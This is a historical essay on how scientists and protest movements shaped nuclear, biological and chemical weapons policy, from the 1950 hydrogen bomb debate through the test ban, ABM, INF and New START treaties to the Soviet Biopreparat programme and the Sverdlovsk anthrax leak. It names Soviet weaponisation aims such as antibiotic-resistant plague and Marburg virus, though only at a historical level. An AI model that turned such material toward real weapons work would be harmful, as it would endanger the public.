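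Officials' belief that a rival was building the weapon seems to explain why expert advice against the hydrogen bomb failed in 1950, but it does not explain the earlier cases. Advice also failed in 1945, when Germany had surrendered and American leaders did not think they were racing Japan to a bomb. In 1940, fear of a German bomb finally made the secrecy scheme work. A rival makes it harder to follow advice to give something up, but easier to follow advice to deny the rival something. The experts were also divided in 1950, as Teller and Lawrence had great prestige and gave Truman a scientific case for going ahead.

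The eight advisers took the Soviet Union into account. They disagreed with the Joint Chiefs over whether the United States could survive a Soviet lead, which is the dispute Jervis described. Physicists could estimate the hydrogen bomb's power, but they had no special authority on how Stalin would behave if he alone had one.

Many later writers have doubted that any agreement with Stalin was possible. Soviet physicists had been working on hydrogen bomb designs since at least 1948. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, gave strong testimony on this point, since he later became a dissident and had no reason to flatter the Soviet government. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in either case.

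But it counts mainly against the idea that American restraint alone would have been enough. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge depended less on Soviet goodwill, because the United States could have continued research and resumed building once it detected a test. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful design in August 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. If Stalin had cheated, the Americans might have lost their lead and spent a year or two catching up, while still holding several hundred atomic bombs. An agreement was unlikely, but Truman's government never offered one, though an offer would have been less risky than his advisers feared.

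### What the scientists restrained

The scientists never stopped their own government from developing, testing, deploying or using a nuclear weapon that it wanted. They did restrict publication of nuclear research for about five years, until the government published a general account of the science in August 1945. They also got the weapons programme moved from the army to civilian control in 1947, and a civilian department still runs the American weapons laboratories.

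The secrecy scheme shows the scientists' own role most clearly, because physicists ran it without government participation. The 1946 Act is better evidence of influence over a reluctant institution, because the War Department wanted a different law and scientists led the public campaign against the department's version. They needed Congress and a divided administration to win, and although the army lost control of the arsenal, the arsenal kept growing. The scientists who opposed using the bomb in 1945 and developing the hydrogen bomb in 1950 had good access to the government but no public campaign behind them, and they lost to officials who saw great military value in going ahead.

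The plan for international control failed in 1946, but the International Atomic Energy Agency later took up its idea of inspections that give early warning, which Rosenthal and Stern trace to the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections became the basis for verifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, and they apply mainly to countries that have agreed not to build the bomb.

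## Public movements against nuclear testing and the arms build-up, 1954–2026

The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 gave their advice in secret, so no public movement could support them. That changed in 1954, when fallout from a hydrogen bomb test made people ill. Over the next three decades, campaigners opposed nuclear tests, missile defences and new missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union eventually signed treaties on all three. Most of those treaties have since ended, and the last treaty limiting long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

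### Fallout and the test ban, 1954–1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what the designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on people on nearby islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the zone the Americans had closed to shipping. The whole crew fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Over the next year or so, about 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing.

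Few people ever saw a missile, but fallout from nuclear tests got into their food. A nuclear explosion produces strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. It falls on pasture, passes through cows into milk, and settles in children's bones and teeth. American officials maintained that the doses were too small to worry about. Scientists outside the government could dispute this with some authority because they could measure fallout themselves. They had no such advantage in 1949, when the argument depended on what Stalin would do.

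Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, began a petition in 1957 for an international agreement to stop testing. More than 9,000 scientists had signed by January 1958, when he gave it to the UN secretary-general, and the total later passed 11,000. A Senate subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and demanded the names of people who had helped collect signatures, but he refused. In St Louis, scientists and residents began collecting children's milk teeth at the end of 1958, and parents eventually sent in about 300,000. The first results, in 1961, showed that children born in the mid-1950s had absorbed several times as much strontium-90 as those born at the start of the decade.

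President Eisenhower was open to arms control, but he preferred his own proposals, such as "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share civilian nuclear technology. Protest at home and abroad forced him to seriously consider halting tests. Elections seem to have mattered less, since Adlai Stevenson lost heavily to Eisenhower in 1956 after campaigning for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. The Soviet Union added to the pressure in March 1958 by announcing a halt to its testing, just after finishing a large test series. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions as small as five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower then offered to suspend tests, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped.

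This moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. It restrained only testing, and the American stockpile grew from about 7,000 warheads in 1958 to more than 20,000 in 1961. The Soviet Union had secretly prepared new tests while the talks continued, and it resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States resumed testing underground within two weeks. In October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history.

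Negotiators wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how to detect underground ones. Debris from a test in the air drifts across borders, where the other side's aircraft can collect it, as American aircraft did after the first Soviet test in 1949. A small underground test produces tremors much like those of an earthquake, and in 1959 American scientists reported that the two were harder to tell apart than the Geneva experts had thought. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle a doubtful case. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept up to three inspections a year, but President Kennedy wanted at least seven. Soviet officials saw inspectors as spies, and Coe and Vaynman consider this problem the main obstacle to arms control. A ban on tests above ground avoided the problem because neither side had to admit the other's inspectors.

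A ban that allowed underground tests also restricted the armed forces less than a full ban would have, because weapons laboratories could go on improving their designs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after Kennedy promised them an active programme of underground tests. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

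By the usual counts, the United States carried out about 350 nuclear tests through 1963 and about 680 from 1964 until it stopped in 1992. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 before the 1963 treaty and nearly 500 after it. Almost all the earlier Soviet tests were in the atmosphere, and the later ones were underground. France and China did not sign the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

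The campaign may have helped bring about the treaty, which ended the kind of testing that frightened parents. But each side could also detect these tests without inspectors, so two governments that cared nothing for public opinion might have chosen the same limit. The American and Soviet governments had other motives too. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Kennedy hoped a ban would make it harder for China to get the bomb.

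Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, the main American group against testing, visited Khrushchev in April 1963. He told Kennedy afterwards that Khrushchev felt misled, because he had understood from American contacts that three inspections would be enough. Cousins urged Kennedy to make a new offer of peace in a speech, which Kennedy did in June. Cousins then helped run the public campaign for ratification. Kennedy already wanted a treaty, and Cousins helped him get one. The movement against testing also explains why the issue was on the agenda at all, since no army had asked for a ban. Once the fallout stopped, however, most of the public lost interest, and underground testing continued for decades with much less opposition.

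### Missile defence, 1967–1972

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, announced Sentinel, a system of interceptor missiles to protect American cities against a small Chinese attack. Many scientists thought missile defences would make everyone less safe. An attacker can add warheads and decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors, so a country whose rival builds defences will probably build more missiles. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike. Each side would then have more reason to fear a first strike by the other. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained the technical weaknesses of such systems in *Scientific American* in March 1968.

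People near the planned sites had a simpler objection. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the army wanted to put them near Boston, Chicago, Seattle and other cities. Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory helped organise opposition in the Chicago suburbs, and in January 1969 a large and hostile crowd met army officers in Reading, Massachusetts. The new Nixon administration suspended the work in February and in March replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment to protect missile bases on the northern plains, away from the suburbs.

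Moving the sites satisfied many of the local protesters but not the scientists, who took their case to Congress. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie by voting against the amendment. Safeguard went ahead, but half the Senate had been willing to give up a weapon the president said the country needed, which was much more than opponents of the hydrogen bomb had achieved.

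Meanwhile, scientists were making the same argument to their Soviet colleagues. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists from both blocs together to discuss nuclear dangers in private. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Many Soviet participants found it strange to object to a defence. Premier Alexei Kosygin took the same view when he met President Johnson in June 1967. A month later, Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of an agreement to limit missile defences. By 1970, Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences even more than one on offensive missiles.

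Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Each side checked the other's compliance by its own means, such as satellites. CNAS credits the success of such treaties partly to the fact that only two countries had to agree.

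The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a network of experts made the treaty possible. In his account, American scientists and strategists worked out a theory of arms control in the late 1950s, carried it into the Kennedy administration, and then spread it to the Soviet Union, so the two governments entered the negotiations with a shared understanding of the problem. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, used Russian archives and interviews with activists and policymakers to trace how such contacts influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev to the early 1990s. He disputes a common view that Pugwash and similar movements had a negligible effect.

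Other explanations of the treaty rely on cost and strategy. Soviet engineers had trouble with their system around Moscow and had already scaled it back, while the Americans had better technology and could have won a race in defences. In June 1968 the Senate voted to fund Sentinel, and within days the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on missile defence. Nixon's advisers concluded that the Soviet Union negotiated because the United States was building. Both countries were also developing missiles with multiple warheads, which would have overwhelmed any defence they could afford.

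The evidence for cost and strategy is good, but they don't fully explain why Soviet leaders chose to limit missile defences. A government can also respond to a rival's defences by building more missiles or improving its own defences. The choice makes more sense if Soviet leaders had come to accept that defences could be dangerous, an argument Soviet scientists were hearing at Pugwash years before their government adopted it. They might also have worked it out for themselves, as physicists with the same facts often do. The network probably helped bring about the treaty sooner, but both governments were giving up a weapon that did not work well. The treaty left offensive weapons to a separate, weaker agreement that did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

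### The nuclear freeze, 1980–1984

By 1980 US-Soviet relations had worsened again. The Soviet Union had deployed new SS-20 missiles within range of western Europe and invaded Afghanistan. NATO had decided to answer the SS-20s with American cruise and Pershing II missiles if negotiations failed. In the United States, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the two superpowers simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

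Peace groups had been calling for a halt by the United States alone. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that Forsberg told them most Americans would support a halt if it also applied to the Soviet Union. Early results supported her. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze approved it. Of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan that day, 30 also voted for the freeze, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

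Reagan's administration then began a large arms build-up, and some of its officials talked about fighting a limited nuclear war. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed the nuclear freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze referendum approved it. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found about 72 per cent of Americans in favour and 20 per cent against.

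White House records show that officials took the movement seriously. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in April 1982 that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge", Maar reports. Another aide recommended borrowing the freeze's language to win over some of its supporters. Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, later told Wittner that he had organised officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to argue against the freeze around the country. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. The American bishops had endorsed a halt to the arms race, so the administration also worried about Catholic voters, a narrow plurality of whom had supported Reagan in 1980.

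The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, weakened by amendments, in May 1983. Three weeks later it voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Republican Senate rejected the freeze. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. Maar argues that politicians had used the freeze to win votes while compromising on its substance, so that the campaign became "the victim of its own successes". Congress did later limit the MX to 50 missiles, half of what Reagan had asked for, though cost and disputes over where to base it were major reasons.

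In March 1983 Reagan also responded to the public's fears by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly from space. Maar thinks SDI let the White House take over the movement's momentum, because it promised to make nuclear weapons useless without requiring the United States to stop building them. In 1985 physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell organised a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. Thousands of scientists signed, including more than half the professors in the 20 leading American physics departments. But most of the money went to weapons laboratories and defence companies, which had plenty of staff willing to do the work. The signers probably helped SDI's critics in Congress, which gave the programme less than Reagan requested, but the research continued.

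### Protest, Gorbachev and the 1987 treaty

Wittner writes that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement his predecessors negotiated. Yet his administration began talks with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, and on strategic arms the following June. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) tested whether protest affected such decisions. He used case studies and a statistical analysis of when the United States was willing to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant cause of that willingness.

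Contemporary evidence supports him. During the freeze debate, The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control* said that antinuclear feeling in Europe had forced the missile talks to start early, and predicted that the freeze could do the same for strategic arms. In a speech in November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. An article on the History News Network quotes an official who called the offer "key to dealing with that popular, street-level criticism". On the evening of the speech, the State Department's Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners.

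Protest had brought the Americans to the table, but officials can enter talks without wanting an agreement. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers saw both the zero option and Reagan's strategic proposals as attempts to produce a stalemate. Under the zero option, the Soviet Union would have had to destroy missiles it already had in exchange for an American promise not to deploy new ones. It refused, and in November 1983 the American missiles began arriving in Europe despite enormous demonstrations. The Soviet negotiators then walked out.

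Reagan's language did change. From April 1982 he said repeatedly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told George Shultz, his Secretary of State, that if arms control remained an issue he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner sees this as a response to the protests. Some biographers think Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons. The two accounts are compatible, since public pressure may have encouraged a wish that his advisers did not share. His remark to Shultz is the strongest evidence that protest influenced him personally, because he was speaking in private and gave political pressure as a reason.

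No treaty followed until after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, when the freeze campaign was already in decline. Military spending was a heavy burden on the stagnating Soviet economy, which gave him reason to want better relations with the West. In February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on intermediate-range missiles also restrict SDI. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Inspectors told the banned SS-20 from a permitted missile that looked the same by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

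Supporters of the build-up argue that the American deployments gave Gorbachev a reason to negotiate and that a freeze would have left the SS-20s in place. They have a point, since a freeze in 1982 would have prevented the deployment of the American missiles that Reagan later traded for Soviet ones. Soviet economic problems also explain a good deal, but not why Gorbachev accepted these terms. Intermediate-range missiles were a small part of the Soviet military budget, and he gave up far more of them than the Americans did.

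Wittner's explanation is that Gorbachev had absorbed the ideas of the Western peace movement and met its leaders often. Gorbachev said so in 1988, but to an American newspaper whose readers he had reason to flatter. Scientists had more specific influence. In February 1987 Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly that the Soviet Union should stop making a missile agreement depend on SDI. Gorbachev did so two weeks later. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install earthquake monitors near the main Soviet test site, when the two governments could not agree on monitoring. The project showed that Soviet leaders would accept foreign equipment, and it weakened the old claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests.

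The protesters helped get the zero option proposed, and Gorbachev accepted it. Reagan's officials had made the offer partly because they expected a refusal, but once it was public they could not easily withdraw it. So the movement probably influenced the terms of the INF Treaty, while the change of Soviet leader best explains why there was a treaty at all. Wittner goes further, writing that by the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. Testing did stop, but the US Navy began deploying the new Trident II missile in 1990.

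### The end of the treaties, 2002–2026

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and regarded the treaty as a leftover of the Cold War. Russia objected and declared itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty did not limit China's missiles.

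That left New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the numerical limits (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). In September 2025 he offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but *What comes after New START?*, from Stanford University's CISAC, reports that Washington ignored the offer, which did not include verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

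Advocates of arms control had warned against letting the New START limits lapse. Kimball (2026), in *On Nuclear Disarmament*, expected that without limits each side would probably put more warheads on its existing missiles, the first such increase in more than 35 years. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, argued for letting the limits lapse. He counted at least nine arms control agreements that Russia had violated under Putin, and thought it unwise to accept a cap that the United States could not verify while China was becoming a second nuclear rival. Weaver's objection about verification is reasonable, but satellites could still have counted missile silos, submarines and bombers, though not the warheads on each missile. His objection about China is harder to answer, because a limit that suits two rivals may not suit either once a third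 is quickly adding weapons.

At the start of 2026 Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China about 620, according to estimates by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. China's government says Russia and the United States should reduce their arsenals first. The Trump administration wants a treaty that includes China, and Russia wants Britain and France included too, Fox News reported in *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

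The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need for talks as soon as possible, but its spokesman rejected an informal extension of the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that by August no dialogue was under way and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

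On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and no limits. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations notes in *From declaration to feasibility* that the United States and Russia still carry out some Cold War measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, such as notifying each other of missile launches and running crisis centres around the clock. No treaty limits the size of their strategic forces.

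### What the movements restrained

| Limit | What the states gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | All nuclear tests | 1958–1961 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Tests in the air, in space and under water | In force since 1963 |
| ABM Treaty | Deploying nationwide missile defences | 1972–2002 |
| INF Treaty | Having, making or flight-testing ground-launched missiles of medium range | 1988–2019 |
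| New START | Deploying more than a set number of strategic weapons | 2011–2026 |

Public campaigns influenced the test ban more than they influenced later arms control agreements. They made a halt in testing a political issue when the armed forces had no interest in one, although Kennedy's and Khrushchev's fear of war and the ease of detecting atmospheric tests also made the treaty possible. In the dispute over anti-ballistic missiles, local opposition got the interceptors moved, scientists nearly won a Senate vote, and an expert network helped persuade Soviet officials to accept a limit that already made sense on cost and technical grounds. The freeze campaign pushed Reagan into talks, and European protest shaped the proposal that became the INF Treaty, but neither stopped the missiles from arriving in Europe. Governments and arms control specialists produced New START without pressure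 from a mass movement, and no such movement defended it in 2026.

Officials often calmed the public while keeping the weapons. They moved tests underground and interceptors away from the suburbs, and they responded to the nuclear freeze campaign by promising missile defence. Each time, the people who had been most alarmed had less reason to keep protesting.

The restraint that lasted longest also demanded the least of the armed forces and was the easiest to verify. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, until one government decided the limits no longer suited it. Some of their effects have outlasted them, because a country that wants to replace the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty has to build new ones. The two arsenals together have fallen from more than 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 10,500, though most of that reduction followed the end of the Cold War, when the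 governments themselves no longer saw a need for so many.

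## Biological and chemical weapons: a ban without inspection and a ban with it

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. No campaign against nuclear weapons had persuaded a government to abandon a whole class of arms in this way. An international ban without inspectors followed in 1972, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly starting the largest biological weapons programme in history. A ban on chemical weapons, with inspectors, came two decades later, and its members have destroyed all the stocks they declared.

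### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The public controversy began with a test of a chemical weapon, the nerve agent VX, at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. On 13 March 1968 a military aircraft released part of its load too high, and the wind carried the agent off the site. About 6,000 sheep in a nearby valley died or fell so ill that their owners killed them. The army paid for the sheep without publicly accepting blame.

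Early in 1969 Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, began asking what chemical and biological weapons were for. An editorial that year, reprinted in part in the chronology CBW Events, took up his questions, asking whether the United States would answer a germ attack in kind, why nobody had told Americans how to protect themselves, and why the precautions had failed in Utah. In July a nerve gas leak on Okinawa put more than 20 Americans in hospital. Foreign governments were already criticising the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

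Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had asked in the spring for an immediate review of the chemical and biological programmes. His memorandum is the first declassified paper listed in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. So the review started in the department that owned the weapons, under pressure from critics it wanted to quieten.

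Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been working on the subject since 1963, when he spent a summer consulting for the government's arms control agency. When he visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the biological programme, an officer told him that germs would be a much cheaper way to kill people than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was a reason not to develop biological weapons. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it would gain nothing by showing the others a cheap substitute.

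Meselson also knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. He had already persuaded more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition when the two met again by chance at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). He then gave Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. Other scientists had the same access to Kissinger. In August 1969 Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, wrote to "Dear Henry" about a day-long meeting of 29 biologists, chemists, lawyers and disarmament experts, most of whom Kissinger knew (Slater, 1969).

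These advocates had little resistance to overcome. Germs take days to work, the weather can ruin an attack, and the disease may spread to the attacker's own troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive research, but biological weapons had no important place in their war plans. They did not claim that the country needed these weapons to be safe, as they had claimed about the hydrogen bomb. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered the president saying "we'll nuke 'em" if anyone used germs against Americans.

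The weapons could probably have killed on a huge scale, however. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had produced results. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could infect people across thousands of square kilometres. But the United States already had another way to kill on a huge scale.

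Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons shows how much the military's view mattered. The sheep deaths, the Okinawa leak and the protests over Vietnam all concerned chemicals, so public pressure was, if anything, stronger there. But commanders thought they needed nerve gas to deter Soviet use of it, and Nixon renounced only first use. The army kept roughly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents, including the kind that had killed the sheep. He also let the army keep using tear gas in Vietnam, at its request, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the treaties on both kinds of weapon.

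A further argument concerned toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The army wanted to treat them as chemicals and keep them. Meselson wrote against this, and in February 1970 Nixon banned them too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, gives him sole credit for the decision. That is probably too generous, because the United States would have had trouble convincing anyone it had stopped making biological weapons if it had kept factories for bacterial poisons. But officials were divided over a technical question, and one well-placed expert can tip a decision in that situation.

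### A convention without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, then dropped the condition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban also covers the means of delivering them as weapons. Countries that had such weapons were to destroy them within nine months.

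This definition depends on purpose. The same fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and a defensive laboratory needs small amounts of the germs it defends against. An inspector would therefore have to judge a government's intentions from the scale and pattern of its work, and in 1972 few officials thought anyone could do that reliably. The convention created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. No state used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

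American officials accepted this weakness because the United States had already given up the weapons. In the two-state example, a government that would hold back regardless of what its rival does needs no verification to keep its own promise. But the Soviet Union had not given up its weapons.

### What the Soviet Union did after signing

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to expand the biological weapons programme to between 1969 and 1971. The programme had run since 1928 and had made weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox, but by the late 1960s it had stalled. Soviet biology had not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose theories had led Stalin to suppress genetics, and most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germs unnecessary. According to one former weapons scientist, the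 high command considered closing the programme. Soviet and American officers had thus come to much the same view of biological weapons.

Scientists then moved the Soviet government in the opposite direction. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a young chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for molecular biology and feared that his country was falling behind the West. Several former colleagues said he had no personal interest in weapons. He is said, perhaps falsely, to have remarked that party leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. He reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country's defence required genetic engineering, the newly discovered means of moving genes between organisms. His chief ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who already ran the biological programme and wanted to save it.

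Nixon's renunciation might have helped the Soviet officers who thought the weapons pointless. But Smirnov's side probably argued that the Americans had lied and moved the work into companies and universities, and the KGB told weapons scientists the same in briefings. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had encouraged the suspicion in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden biological programme. The book on which FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* is based calls the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

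This account rests on thin evidence, although the programme's existence is not in doubt. The Soviet documents are still secret, and Zilinskas relied mainly on interviews with civilian scientists who were not cleared to know how their leaders reached the decision.

Biopreparat, an agency nominally part of the civilian pharmaceutical industry, ran much of the work for a directorate of the General Staff. The Federation of American Scientists guide *Biological Weapons* dates the agency's founding to 1973 and counts about forty research and production facilities within it. It estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked in the Soviet programme as a whole. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover, some in the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

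The scientists there tried to make natural germs into better weapons. They worked on plague that resisted common antibiotics, and they turned Marburg virus, which had no vaccine and kills most of the people it infects, into a weapon that could be mass-produced. A parallel programme covered diseases of crops and livestock. The Soviet Union also kept smallpox as a weapon, although Soviet vaccine had done much to eradicate the disease by 1980. Some agents were apparently meant for survivors of a nuclear exchange. Many of the scientists Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed thought the real target was China, whose huge population worried Soviet planners.

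The two superpowers reached opposite judgements of biological weapons within about two years of each other. American officials compared these weapons with their nuclear arsenal and saw nothing to gain. Soviet officials thought they were behind in nuclear weapons and had been persuaded that a new science would make biological weapons far more useful.

### The anthrax at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody had replaced it, so the machines ran for several hours without it. Two days later, people in a ceramics factory and a neighbourhood downwind began falling ill. Soviet reports later gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and nobody can settle the number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital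 records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals.

The United States publicly raised the outbreak in March 1980. American intelligence analysts thought the cause was an airborne leak, partly because patients had reportedly died of the lung form of the disease, which is rare in nature. Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, thought the evidence was weaker than it looked and the tainted-meat explanation plausible. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American universities with autopsy photographs and a detailed account of the tainted meat, and several eminent scientists found them convincing. Meselson kept asking to investigate at the site.

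He got there in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been on the day. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran south from Compound 19, and livestock had died along the same line for about 50 kilometres. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1994 Meselson and his colleagues reported in *Science* that an escape from the plant had caused the outbreak.

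The intelligence analysts had been right, and the advocate with the best record on the subject had given too much credit to a false account. He had reason to be careful, because other American government accusations about biological and toxin weapons had not held up well. But the dispute lasted 13 years largely because no neutral body had the right to visit the city. Inspectors with access to the patients' families could have drawn the same map in 1979.

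### The admission, and the failed protocol

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts restricted access, but at one institute the experts found a chamber built for explosive tests, which making medicines does not require. Boris Yeltsin, who was Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak and that the country had broken the convention. He ordered the offensive work to stop.

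In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its biological sites, but the Defence Ministry never opened its own institutes. Since Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999, Russia has again said that the Soviet work was purely defensive. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose book is the main history of the Soviet programme, call the present situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" because outsiders do not know what the three military institutes are doing.

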